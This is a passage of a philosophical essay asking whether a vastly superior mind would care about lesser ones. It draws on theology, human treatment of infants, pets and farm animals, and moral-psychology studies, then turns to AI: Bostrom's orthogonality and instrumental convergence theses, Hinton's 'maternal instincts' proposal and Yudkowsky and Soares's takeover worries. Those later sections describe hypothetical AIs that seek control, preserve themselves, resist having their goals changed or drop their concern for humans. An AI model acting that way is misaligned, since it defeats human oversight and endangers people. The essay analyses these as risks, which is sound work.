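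They also distinguish relationships that are merely incongruous from relationships that are improper. Intimacy between God and a human being may be awkward, but it doesn't insult God's worth the way intimacy with someone who perpetually cursed him would. So they think the reasons against it are usually weak. They claim only that it is at least as plausible that God has requiring reasons of love as that he doesn't, but they argue that certain theological data make their view as a whole more probable than Murphy's. Their view also depends on God being loving, so it gives us no reason to expect care from a superior mind that might not be.

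### The size gap and grace

In *Horrors in theological context*, the theologian Marilyn McCord Adams traces the idea of a "size gap" between God and creatures to the Book of Job. In *Neglected Values, Shrunken Agents, Happy Endings* (2002), she says that nothing we do is in itself a fitting response to God, just as a worm shows people no more respect by wiggling to the right than to the left. She agrees with the medieval Franciscans that finite goods cannot command God's will. Human beings are more valuable than worms, but only by a finite amount.

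Katherin Rogers complained that Adams's view left no difference in God's eyes between Hitler and Mother Teresa. Adams replied that the moral difference between them is real and very large when we compare human beings with one another, and that it also affects how each of them can work with God. But she said it does not entitle Mother Teresa to eternal life, because even the most mature human adult is an infant compared with God.

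Adams takes the comparison with infants from Julian of Norwich, a medieval English mystic, and it is more hopeful than the comparison with a worm. An infant hasn't earned anything either, but a good mother loves it anyway. Adams says a mother's love begins with joy, wonder and a wish to help the child grow up, until the two can be lifelong friends. So we can still be loved even if the gap leaves us with no claim based on merit. The comparison fits less well if the gap is permanent, since most babies grow up. But mothers also love children whose minds will never develop far, so the love does not depend on expecting the gap to close.

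Robert Merrihew Adams made this kind of love part of his account of God's goodness. In *Must God Create the Best?* (1972), he defines grace as a disposition to love that does not depend on the merit of the person loved. He then suggests that grace is better described as seeing what is valuable in someone without worrying about whether more of it could have been found in someone else. Unlike Nygren's agape, grace in this sense can respond to something in the person.

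Adams argues that a perfectly good God need not make the best world he can. Plato thought that making a worse one would show a defect such as envy. Adams replies that God has not wronged the creatures he might have made instead, because they do not exist. The creatures he did make have no complaint either if they would not have existed in the best world, have lives worth living, and are as happy as they could have been in any other world. Adams thinks that choosing to create them could be an act of grace. He quotes Psalm 8, where the psalmist asks what man is that God should be mindful of him. Adams reads this as surprise that God cares about us, not confidence that we were the best choice.

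Rowe, in *Can God Be Free?*, argues on the contrary that if there is a best world God could create, God is not free to create any other. Adams discusses a counterexample raised against him. A couple want a child with a severe intellectual disability, so they take a drug that causes one, and then give the child a loving and mostly happy life. Most of us think they did something wrong, even if the child would not otherwise have existed. But we object to their taking the drug, and we don't think they should love the child less now that she is here. So the case does not count against grace toward those who already exist.

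Murphy and Robert Adams agree that God might love us without our deserving it. Murphy thinks a being could be perfect without ever loving this way, but Adams thinks a perfect being must, because such grace is part of perfect goodness.

### What changes if the superior mind is not perfect

A mind far more capable than ours might still make mistakes, want things without good reason, and be in danger. If so, several steps in these arguments would fail.

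| Claim | Why it is supposed to hold of a perfect being | Would it hold of any far superior mind? |
|---|---|---|
| It does not need our cooperation | Nothing can harm it or add to what it has | Only if we have nothing it needs and cannot threaten it |
| It need not sympathise with us | Sympathy is a feature of human nature | Yes, though it might happen to sympathise |
| It is not one person among equally real others | Everything else depends on it | No |
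| Our happiness adds no value to the world | All goodness is already in it | No |
| It should have as few duties as possible | Sovereignty is one of its perfections | No |
| It never intends evil | Aiming at evil would make it worse | Not necessarily |
| It helps if it has most reason to | It has no desires that could interfere | Not necessarily |

A superior but imperfect mind would have fewer excuses for ignoring us than a perfect one. Korsgaard argues that anyone who pursues her own good must take other creatures' good seriously. Because an imperfect mind would be one being among others, however able, her argument could apply to it unless it was an egoist or had no good of its own. It also could not claim that our happiness was only a share in its goodness.

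But we would be less sure of what it would do. Murphy holds that a perfect being would never aim to harm us, and Wilson's argument gives some reason to expect that such a being would help us. Neither conclusion applies to a mind that could be cruel, or that could see a good reason to help us and still prefer to do something else.

Aristotle thought a king was already too far above most of his subjects to be their friend, so his limit on friendship applies even when the superior is not perfect. Grace does not require perfection either. Robert Adams says people ought to have it too, and the shepherd shows something like it if he looks at his old dog without wondering whether he could have had a better one.

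## How people treat infants, pets and farm animals

We can observe how people treat babies, dogs and pigs, unlike how a god treats people. In each case, a mind has nearly complete power over a much less capable one. We can ask whether people care about the less capable one for its own sake, what makes them care, and how far their care extends.

### Infants

A newborn cannot return a favour, and looking after it takes a great deal of its parents' sleep and money. Few parents would swap it for a baby that slept better, and most would go on loving it if they learned that it would never repay them. By the tests that distinguish care from disguised use, parental love is one of the clearest cases of care. If parents do not value their children for the children's own sake, then probably no one values anyone that way, which is the egoist view that Batson tried to refute.

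In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour such costly help. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives tends to help copies of itself. In Hamilton's formula, a tendency to help spreads if

*r* × *B* > *C*

Here *C* is what the helper loses and *B* is what the relative gains, both in numbers of offspring. The relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the two share a given gene by descent, which is 1/2 for a parent and child and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a mother has one fewer child because she protects her daughter. The tendency to protect daughters will spread if the protection lets the daughter have more than two extra children, because 1/2 × 2 = 1. A first cousin would need to have more than eight extra children. Biologists call this process kin selection.

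Rats show how much parental care can depend on hormones. A female rat that has never had young usually avoids or even attacks pups. In the early 1970s, Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt transfused blood from rats that had just given birth into rats that had not, and the recipients began looking after pups within about a day. But many females also start caring for pups without a transfusion after about a week with them. Human care seems to depend less strictly on hormones. A mother's oxytocin rises during birth and breastfeeding, and a man's testosterone tends to fall when he becomes a father, but adoptive parents can love a child without having gone through the pregnancy.

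The zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested in 1943 that large eyes, round cheeks and a big forehead make adults want to look after a baby. Later experimenters altered photographs of babies to exaggerate or reduce these features, and adults generally felt more inclined to care for the rounder-faced ones. Natural selection favoured care for relatives, but people respond to a round face whether or not the baby is theirs. They can therefore feel the same way about an adopted child or a puppy.

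Parents do far more for their own children than for anyone else's, and some give up their own. In the nineteenth century, parents left tens of thousands of babies a year at Europe's foundling hospitals, often because they were poor or unmarried, and a large share of those babies died.

Infants are also imperfect evidence about lasting gaps in mental ability, because most of them grow up. Some parents, such as Kittay, love a child whose disability makes the gap lasting, and many people nurse a husband or mother with dementia while the gap widens. But the disabled child is still the parents' own, and the husband with dementia was once his wife's equal, so neither case is much evidence about care for a creature that is neither a relative nor a former equal.

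### Pets

Pets are better evidence than infants because they are not related to their owners and will never match them in intelligence. Some people risk their lives for their pets. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, many owners refused to leave without their animals, which many rescuers would not take. In a survey for the Fritz Institute, a disaster-relief charity, 44% of those who had chosen to stay gave their pets as a reason. Money does not explain why someone would stay in a flooding city with an old cat. Wanting a cat's company does not explain it either, since he could get another cat after the flood.

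Other owners give their animals up. Shelter Animals Count, which collects figures from American shelters, estimates that 5.8 million cats and dogs entered shelters and rescue organisations in 2024. Most were strays, but owners had handed in about three in ten. People adopted 4.2 million animals that year, and shelters put down about 600,000. Some owners give up a dog in tears because they have lost their home or can't pay for an operation, so the figures don't show how many never cared. They do show that care for pets is less secure than care for children. In an essay in The Point, Korsgaard observes that people buy their pets toys and medical insurance but turn them out in hard times, which they ordinarily would not do to a child.

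Korsgaard also points out that keeping an animal for affection is a way of using it. She compares this with George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, in which young Dorothea marries an elderly scholar because she longs to devote herself to something great. Dorothea means well but is slow to notice that her husband has needs of his own. A dog owner can make the same mistake. He may dote on his dog and feed her from his plate until she can hardly walk, without ever considering what her life is like for her.

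Breeding makes this mistake worse. According to *Why people eat animals*, people tend to prefer dogs with baby-like features as pets, and owners treat such dogs more humanely. But breeders who select for two of these features, a flat face and large eyes, also produce dogs that struggle to breathe, such as many pugs and French bulldogs. In 2022 the French bulldog became the American Kennel Club's most registered breed. An owner can love her bulldog for his own sake and pay for surgery to open his airways, but the demand for dogs that look like him is more like the collector's taste for butterflies.

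So at least some people care for pets for the pets' own sake, even though the pets will never match them in mental ability. Living together seems to be a large part of the cause, along with pets' resemblance to babies and thousands of years of breeding for animals that people like to have around. The care usually extends only to animals in the household, and someone who would stay in a flood for his dog may still eat pork.

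### Farm animals

People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, according to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. About nine in ten are chickens, and about 1.5 billion are pigs. The total leaves out fish, because official statistics record them by weight. Chickens raised for meat usually live for about six weeks, and breeders have made them grow so fast that many have trouble walking.

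Some farmers care about their animals for the animals' sake. A farmer may sit up all night with a sick calf that will never be worth the vet's bill, and feel sad when she sends it to the abattoir two years later. But she couldn't stay in business if she always put the calf first, and few people get to know any individual chicken in a shed of 30,000. People consider the welfare of most farm animals mainly when it affects what the animals produce, just as an owner who wants prize money considers a racehorse's welfare mainly when it affects how the horse runs.

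Recognising that animals matter for their own sake need not change how people treat them very much. In 1981 the Dutch government declared that animals have "intrinsic value", meaning value apart from their usefulness to people. It concluded that their interests no longer automatically came second to human ones. The Animals Act of 2011 also recognises this value and requires officials to take full account of it when they make rules about animals, but without prejudice to other legitimate interests. Farming is one of those interests, and the Netherlands still keeps roughly ten million pigs.

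An animal can have moral standing and still lose whenever its interests conflict with ours, so the law may not be hypocritical. Korsgaard says most people agree that we need a good reason to hurt an animal, but then accept almost any reason except malicious pleasure. The law requires officials to weigh the pig's interests but doesn't specify how much weight to give them, so a pig whose interests count a little may be treated much the same as one whose interests don't count at all.

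### Meat and the minds of animals

People often say that they eat pigs and not dogs because dogs are special, and their affection for dogs does explain part of the difference. Caviola and Capraro's *Liking but devaluing animals* (2020) suggests that people favour dogs when they go by their feelings, but give dogs and pigs roughly equal moral status when they think it over. Eating an animal also seems to change what people believe about its mind.

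Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, asked 71 Australian psychology students to rate 32 animals for mental capacities such as fear, pain, memory and planning. Excluding the eight vegetarians, the researchers found that students attributed less mind to the animals they were more willing to eat (a correlation of −0.42). This may be because people choose to eat animals that have less of a mind. To test whether seeing an animal as food also leads people to attribute less mind to it, the researchers showed 66 meat-eating students pictures of a cow and a sheep in a field. They told each student that one animal would spend its time grazing and that the other would go to a slaughterhouse and then to supermarkets. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the grazing animal's mental capacities 4.30 on average and the other animal's 4.08.

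The difference is small, but nothing about the animals could have justified it. In another experiment, Bastian's team found that people who expected to eat meat soon attributed less of a mind to an animal, and that doing so made them feel less bad. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), people who had just eaten dried beef attributed a lower moral status to a cow than people who had eaten nuts. Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of "Food Animals"* describes an experiment by Boyka Bratanova's team about tree kangaroos in Papua New Guinea. Americans who read that local people eat the animals judged the animals less capable of suffering than did Americans who read only that the animals live there.

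If people ate pigs only because they underestimated the animals' intelligence, better information would help. *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (Piazza and Loughnan, 2016) tested this in stages. The first used a fictional animal, the "trablan", supposedly discovered by scientists on another planet. Of 59 Americans, about half read that trablans use tools and learn rules, and the rest read that they do neither. The participants then voted on whether the scientists, who already had enough food, should start hunting trablans. Among those who read about clever trablans, 93.5% voted no, compared with 60.7% of those who read about stupid ones, so intelligence did matter to people when their own meals were not involved.

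Next, the researchers recruited 178 people in Britain, excluded those who didn't eat pork, and gave the rest a description of pigs, trablans or tapirs, which are pig-like animals that people eat in parts of Asia and South America. The description said that the animal was either cleverer or less clever than a dog, and apart from the animal's name, the wording was the same for all three animals. Participants gave clever tapirs and trablans higher moral standing than less clever ones, but intelligence made no difference for pigs, even though participants rated the clever pigs just as intelligent as the clever tapirs.

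In the last experiment, people predicted that learning how clever pigs are would make others much more concerned about them. When they learned it themselves, their concern stayed low. This is probably the most worrying finding for anyone who hopes that a greater mind will treat us well once it understands us. These people understood that pigs are clever and agreed that intelligence matters in general, but failed to apply this where it would have meant giving something up. The bias may be specific to human psychology, though, and we can't assume that another kind of mind would share it.

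### Capability or species?

People could instead put human beings first because other animals are less capable. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of capability from that of species. They recruited 2,217 Americans online for six studies and excluded some for failing attention or comprehension checks.

In the first study, 250 people read about a research centre where scientists compare how chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans solve puzzles. In the story, some of the chimpanzees had the same abilities as some of the humans, others had greater or lesser abilities, and all of them could suffer equally. The participants had to decide who should receive a single dose of life-saving medicine. When the human and the chimpanzee were equally capable, more than three-quarters chose the human. When the chimpanzee was more capable, 66% still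 chose the human and 13.6% chose the chimpanzee.

A second study, with 253 people, included chimpanzees scientifically enhanced to a human level or beyond. When the chimpanzee was more capable than the human, 53.3% chose to save the human, which is not reliably different from half, 28.9% chose the chimpanzee, and the rest thought it equally right to save either. Capability therefore affects whom people choose to save, but most people do not rank lives by it alone. When the choice was between two humans of different ability, 47.4% thought it equally right to save either.

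These participants might have thought, like Scanlon, that what is normal for a creature's species matters more than its own abilities. To test this, the researchers asked 559 people to choose between a human and either a monkey or an "Atlan", an invented extraterrestrial. Some read that Atlans are normally as intelligent as humans, and others that they are normally as intelligent as monkeys. In both versions, individual Atlans could be exceptions. The species norm made no significant difference. On average, 55.1% put the human ahead of Atlans from the more intelligent species, and 60.2% put the human ahead of those from the less intelligent one. Philosophers who appeal to a species norm may still be right, but most people don't seem to base their choices on one.

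People treated monkeys worse than Atlans. Across comparable choices, 85.3% put the human ahead of the monkey. In a later study with 249 people, 57% were willing to harm a monkey to help a human, but only 35.1% were willing to harm an Atlan, even though they rated typical monkeys and Atlans about equally for mental capacity and likeness to humans. The researchers had predicted this because they suspected that people are biased against whatever they class as an animal. A simpler explanation might be that people have long used monkeys, but not Atlans, in laboratories.

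All these dilemmas measure whom people would save first, which is different from whether they care. The dilemmas are also imaginary, and some people may not have believed that a chimpanzee could be exactly as capable as a human, even though they were told to assume it.

### Children and adults

If people were simply born putting humans first, we would expect young children to do it too. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) asked 207 American children aged five to nine, and 222 adults, which of two sinking boats they would save. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. The table shows their choices when each boat had one passenger.

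| | Saved the human | Saved the animal | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, human or dog | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Adults, human or dog | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Children, human or pig | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Adults, human or pig | 93% | 3% | 4% |

When asked to choose between saving one human and saving 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs and 61% of the adults saved the human. The pattern remained after the researchers excluded those who had saved ten plates rather than a person, so the children were not just choosing the bigger number. The children's ratings of the intelligence of humans, dogs and pigs, and of their ability to feel, were also similar to the adults' ratings.

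The children might have been saying whom they liked rather than what they thought was right. So the researchers asked another 61 children and 64 adults whom "Mr. X", a man who always does the right thing, would save. The children again favoured humans much less than the adults did.

Children who regularly spent time with dogs favoured humans less than other children did. On a scale from about −15 (always save the dogs) to 15 (always save the humans), they averaged −2.3, and the others averaged 2.4. In the first study, the children who spent time with dogs were also kinder to pigs, which suggests that affection for one animal can spread to others. But families who like animals may be more likely to get a dog. Also, neither difference was statistically reliable in the smaller study with Mr. X.

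Wilks and Caviola think that adults' strong preference for humans over animals is partly learned, perhaps in adolescence, when people find out how society uses animals. Their results fit this but don't establish it. Children's answers did not change between the ages of five and nine, so the change would have to come later, and nobody followed the same children into adulthood. The children also came mostly from white, urban families. The researchers acknowledge that many of the children would probably save a boat carrying their mother, regardless of who or what was on the other boat.

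*Children value animals* (Paruzel-Czachura, 2024) later found the same difference between children and adults in Poland. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether children care less about species or less about intelligence. The study included 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. The children, aged six to ten, heard about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and left others unable to speak or plan. Participants chose whether to save a person or a monkey, and the researchers scored each answer as −1 for the person, 1 for the monkey and 0 if they couldn't decide. When the person and the monkey were equally clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14. The Spanish averages were almost the same.

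The researchers also offered a choice between a very clever person and a monkey cleverer than any human being. Adults leaned slightly towards the person, with averages of −0.20 in the United States and −0.09 in Spain. Children leaned towards the monkey, with averages of 0.41 and 0.45. Children may care less about who is human and like the idea of a brilliant monkey. The result doesn't necessarily mean that they admire intelligence more, because American children showed no preference for clever people over less clever ones, although Spanish children did.

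In *Humans first*, people gave more weight to intelligence when they compared two chimpanzees than when they compared two humans, which could itself be a bias in favour of humans. *Becoming Speciesist* found no clear difference of this kind, so the earlier result now looks less certain. The later paper also found no significant difference between children and adults when the choice was between one human and five monkeys, and could not explain why.

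### Whom should the other creature save?

People who prefer humans merely because they are human might think that everyone should prefer humans, or they might think, as Williams did, that each of us may side with our own species. Caviola and colleagues asked 394 people to imagine a group of chimpanzees and a group of equally capable humans trapped without food, with one rescuer who could reach only one group. When the rescuer was human, 79% said the humans should get the food, and when the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60% said the chimpanzees should.

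Another 214 people considered Atlans, creatures as intelligent as humans. When a human rescuer had to choose between a human and an Atlan, 55.8% thought the rescuer should save the human. When the rescuer was an Atlan, 40.1% thought it should save the Atlan, 46.3% said it should flip a coin, and 13.6% said it should save the human. Many people therefore accept that other creatures may favor their own species, though somewhat fewer than accept it for humans. If they are right, a species that far surpassed us could also favor its own members without doing anything wrong.

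Pets are the closest comparison to humans living under a more capable species because owners, unlike parents of infants, don't expect them to grow into equals. But farm animals differ from us in ability by nearly as much as pets do, and pigs do at least as well as dogs on some tests of intelligence, so that difference can't explain why people keep dogs as companions and slaughter pigs. How people treat an animal seems to depend on whether they live with it, whether it looks like a baby, what their neighbours do, and what they want from it. Several of these influences probably depend on our having evolved to raise helpless young. A mind with a different history might lack them, though it might also lack our desire to eat animals.

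## Whether intelligence brings care with it, and whether care can be built in

It would be reassuring if care did not depend on a mind's history, but had a source that every sufficiently intelligent mind shared. One argument says that it does:

1. There are moral truths.
2. The more intelligent a mind is, the more moral truths it discovers.
3. A mind that sees a moral truth is moved to act on it.
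4. One moral truth is that less capable minds matter for their own sake.
5. So the more intelligent a mind is, the more it will care about less capable minds.

This is called the convergence argument because, if it is right, intelligent minds will come to share the same values, whatever values they start with. It depends on all four premises, so someone who thinks each is 80% likely, whether or not the others are true, should think there is about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that all four are true.

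### Would a cleverer mind see that we matter?

A simple Humean, who thinks value depends on the valuer's feelings, will reject the first premise. But suppose the premise is true, and a dog's pain is bad however anyone feels about it. Whether a more intelligent mind is more likely to recognize this depends on what intelligence is.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but he points out that the man could still be very good at planning. He might find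 the best surgeon available and book every operation for a Tuesday. A mind could similarly overlook the badness of a dog's pain and still be superb at everything else.

A defender of the argument can reply that ethics needs no special faculty. People changed their minds about slavery partly by noticing inconsistencies and imagining themselves in someone else's place, and a more intelligent mind should be better at both. That seems right for a mind that considers moral questions, but a mind could spend its time proving theorems without ever wondering whether pigs suffer. Even a mind that has the relevant facts may not apply them, like the pork-eaters in Piazza and Loughnan's study.

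### Would it be moved?

Hume thought that a belief cannot make anyone act without a desire. The shepherd may believe that his dog is in pain, but he will call the vet only if he also wants her pain to stop. On this view, a far more capable mind could know that her pain is bad and do nothing, like Kubala's unmoved reader of the sagas.

Kant disagreed. He thought that reason can move us by itself, and that a perfectly rational being would always do what morality requires. If he was right, and if rationality grows with intelligence, a mind far more intelligent than us might also be far better morally. But Kant did not think that people always do what they see is their duty. He held that morality comes to human beings as a command because we are often inclined to disobey it. His idea of reason also includes asking whether everyone could act on the principle you are acting on, which someone can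 be brilliant at planning without ever doing.

Kant's view also gives little support to the fourth premise, because a greater mind that followed him would value us only if it thought we were rational. Other philosophers' accounts of moral truth would leave us even less secure. If Kagan is right about hierarchy, a greater mind may discover that we count for less than it does.

### The orthogonality thesis

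Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. He pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, at right angles ("orthogonal") to each other, with each point representing a possible mind. His examples include a mind whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that wants to calculate the digits of pi for ever. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

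Hume's view of motivation supports this thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A mind might have a desire strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs gave it. It might never form those beliefs. Or it might work so differently from us that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires.

*The domain of orthogonality*, an online reply to Bostrom, objects that if moral truths motivate whoever sees them, a large part of his graph must be empty. The reply is right that this would rule out some combinations, such as a mind that fully understands that torture is wrong and is completely unmoved. But how much of the graph would be empty depends on how many intelligent minds come to understand such truths and how strongly the truths move them. If the effect is weak, a mind whose goal is to make paperclips might be slightly reluctant to melt down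 a hospital's beds but still do it.

A mind may also have a reason to avoid becoming kinder. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) explains that if you let your motives change, your future self won't pursue your present goals. A mind that wanted only paperclips could foresee that caring about people would lead it to make fewer paperclips, so it might avoid anything likely to make it care, perhaps including moral philosophy. The post adds that Kant's argument could apply at most to agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine might have none of these and still be extremely good at changing the world.

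### No guarantee, but no obstacle

The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence neither guarantees care nor prevents it. A highly intelligent mind could want to count sand, or it could want every old dog to have a warm bed. The shepherd's intelligence has not stopped him from caring about a dog that cannot count her own puppies. The thesis is sometimes treated as a reason for despair, but it allows for kind minds as much as cruel ones. The claim that a vastly superior mind would be bound to regard us as we regard ants needs a separate argument.

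Bostrom is also worried because he thinks a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with anything like human values. He argues that minds with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, a claim he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. Whatever a mind wants to achieve in future, it will usually have a better chance if it still exists, still has the same goal, and has plenty of resources. A mind that cared only about counting sand might therefore want the land we live on, even though it would bear us no ill will.

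We can't infer from this how likely a deliberately made mind is to care, because its makers will not choose its goals at random. Bostrom suggests that we could predict such a mind's behaviour if we knew that its designers had succeeded in giving it a particular goal. A mind made by copying a human brain in software might also inherit the motives of the person copied, though the copying could corrupt them. Either method could produce a mind that cares, whether or not the convergence argument is right.

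### Minds too simple to value anyone

Intelligence might also matter if valuing others at all requires a fairly capable mind. In *Caretakers of value*, Woodward (2024) compares humans with other mammals and argues that being rational means responding appropriately to what has value. He calls persons "caretakers of value" and thinks humans are the only animals that can become persons in this sense.

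Woodward grants that other mammals feel empathy. A chimpanzee may feel bad because another is in distress, so the other matters to it, though usually not very much. He thinks language changed such feelings in humans by giving them ideas of good and bad. They began to feel that other people were valuable, where before they had only enjoyed their company. He cites a report by Dahl and Killen that toddlers at first help mainly as a way of joining in with someone, and as they get older pay more attention to what the person needs.

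The remaining step is self-consciousness, which Woodward thinks differs from ordinary awareness as much as waking differs from dreaming. A self-conscious being can examine its inclinations and decide which to act on. A dog who licks a crying child may be upset by the crying, but on this view she does not judge that the child is worth comforting.

Woodward's claim is about valuing in a full sense that includes grasping another's worth. Care may require less. If the dog wants the child to feel better for the child's sake, she cares about the child even though she has no idea of worth. But she may only want the noise to stop, which is the egoist's explanation of Lincoln and the pigs. So Woodward's claim gives us less reason to doubt that simple minds care about others than to doubt that they value them.

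Woodward says human beings can be caretakers of value "just barely". His ideal caretaker would know everything that has value and what effect each of her actions would have, and a far greater mind might come much closer to that than we do. But Woodward doesn't think that being able to be a caretaker guarantees becoming one. In his view, people become caretakers through their own free choices, and many never do.

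Woodward thinks the ideal caretaker also needs feelings, because nobody fully grasps that something is good unless it attracts them. If so, the convergence argument's third premise is easier to accept, since anyone who sees a moral truth is moved by it. But the second premise is harder to accept, since a mind without the right feelings will not see that truth, however clever it is. Woodward separates the ability to strategise from the ability to recognise which ends are worth pursuing. Bostrom's "intelligence" is mainly the ability to strategise, so Bostrom and Woodward can both be right.

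### Hinton's mothers

If intelligence doesn't bring care with it, developers might try to build care into very capable machines. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern artificial intelligence (AI), proposed this at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts" towards people.

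*‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports Hinton's reasons. He expects any smart AI that pursues goals to also develop the goals of staying alive and getting more control, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. He doesn't think people will be able to dominate machines much cleverer than themselves. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

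Hinton has kept making the proposal. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, mentions a Canadian radio segment in February 2026 and quotes him explaining that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". At a Toronto conference covered in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he said we need to make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves". According to one of his slides, such an AI would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential". He also thinks only caring AIs could protect us from AIs that don't care about us. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

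Hinton wants an AI that would look after us even at its own expense, which would be real care. But a baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and who may pick it up. The old sheepdog has about as much control over the shepherd when she whines at the door. In both cases the less capable one gets what it needs because the other cares, and it has no way to insist if the other stops caring.

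In response to the worry that an AI might stop caring about us, Hinton says most of these AI mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. Bostrom's reasoning supports him. A mind that cares about us can foresee that we would fare worse if it stopped, so it has a reason to keep caring. By the same reasoning, a mind that didn't care would have a reason to resist our attempts to change it, so it is urgent to get the care right at the start.

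Bostrom also lists exceptions, and one of them is a little worrying. A mind may have a reason to delete part of its goals if that part takes up a lot of storage and hardly ever affects what the mind does. A mind that spent most of its time far from human beings might therefore have a reason to delete its concern for us. A mother whose son has emigrated doesn't usually consider whether to go on loving him, but she also can't edit her love the way such a mind might edit its goals.

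### Whether a machine could have them

Boran reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. She adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how it would behave if its incentives changed. She also thinks Hinton's metaphor is sexist, because it treats self-sacrifice as natural for women. Fathers and adoptive parents of both sexes can provide what Hinton is asking for, so he could drop the word "maternal" without losing anything.

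Thagard is probably right that a computer could not have a mother's feelings in the way she has them. But parental care already has partly different causes in rats and in people, and a machine might come to want our good through other causes. If it felt nothing, though, it could not be sad on our behalf, as Darwall thinks a carer would be. It would be more like the farm manager with his health scores, and we would have to hope that it wanted our good itself and not a score that usually went with it.

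### Li and LeCun

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and friend of Hinton's, rejected his framing. Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025) reports her view that people must stay in control of AI from the start. Boran quotes her calling for "human-centred AI" that preserves human dignity and agency. In 2024, Li had told an interviewer in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values* (Issues in Science and Technology) that tools have no values of their own.

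Li's point about agency applies to Hinton's proposal, but her remark about tools doesn't. Maternal instincts would be pointless in a tool, and Hinton is talking about a time when AI is no longer one. Suppose his AI mothers worked perfectly and really wanted us to be happy. They could still fail to respect our agency, just as a mother who treated her forty-year-old son as a baby might love him dearly and still deny him what Darwall calls respect. Hinton could say that good mothers let their children grow up, but on his slide he expects our potential to stay limited, so it's not clear that these mothers would ever think we had grown up.

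Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which engineers build a system that can act only to achieve the goals people give it, within fixed guardrails. These guardrails include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares them to the instincts and drives of animals.

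The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggests. Hinton wants an AI that cares for us as a mother would and that we couldn't dismiss, while LeCun wants one that cannot disobey us. A robot that keeps its knife still because of a rule can keep us safe without caring about us, just as the shepherd might feed a dog he didn't like. That may be all we need from a kitchen robot, but rules are less useful in situations nobody foresaw, when someone who cared about us would still try to work out what was good for us. LeCun's empathy guardrail might help somewhat in those situations, but it is also the guardrail that engineers would find hardest to specify.

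### Would a little care be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that nobody knows how to build any kind of care into an AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies grow AI systems through training and do not choose what the systems come to want. Training rewards behaviour, and many different wants can produce the same behaviour until new options appear. They compare this to our taste for sweet food, which led our ancestors to energy they needed but now leads people to artificially sweetened drinks that contain almost none.

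An AI might still end up caring about us slightly, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would be one of many wants, and that free and flourishing people are unlikely to be what best satisfies it. French bulldogs show the danger, because people who were fond of them bred them into a shape that makes it hard for them to breathe.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued the more hopeful case in online discussions with Soares in 2023. He pointed out that people give some weight, though not much, to what weaker creatures actually want, and do not usually kill them for completely trivial reasons. A mind with the resources of many stars could use a tiny share of them to let humanity live well. Even very slight kindness might therefore be enough, as long as it was directed at us as we are and not at something similar to us. Christiano did not claim that this would make AI safe, and he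 thought many people could still die if machines took control.

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky responded to the argument that a mind that wanted all of the Sun's light would still leave us our share because it would give up very little. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault will not give a stranger $77 just because he would hardly notice. That is true, but a closer comparison might be whether Arnault would kill a stranger for $77. Most people would not, and they would need only a little concern for the stranger to refuse.

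Much depends on how a mind divides its resources among the things it wants. Suppose it gives a weight of *w* to human welfare and 1 − *w* to paperclips, and *w* is one in a billion. If a unit of resources always does the same amount of good wherever it goes, the mind gets most of what it wants by spending everything on paperclips, and we get nothing. But suppose each further unit matters less the more has already gone to the same purpose. On one standard way of writing this down, the mind maximises

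*w* × log(*h*) + (1 − *w*) × log(*p*)

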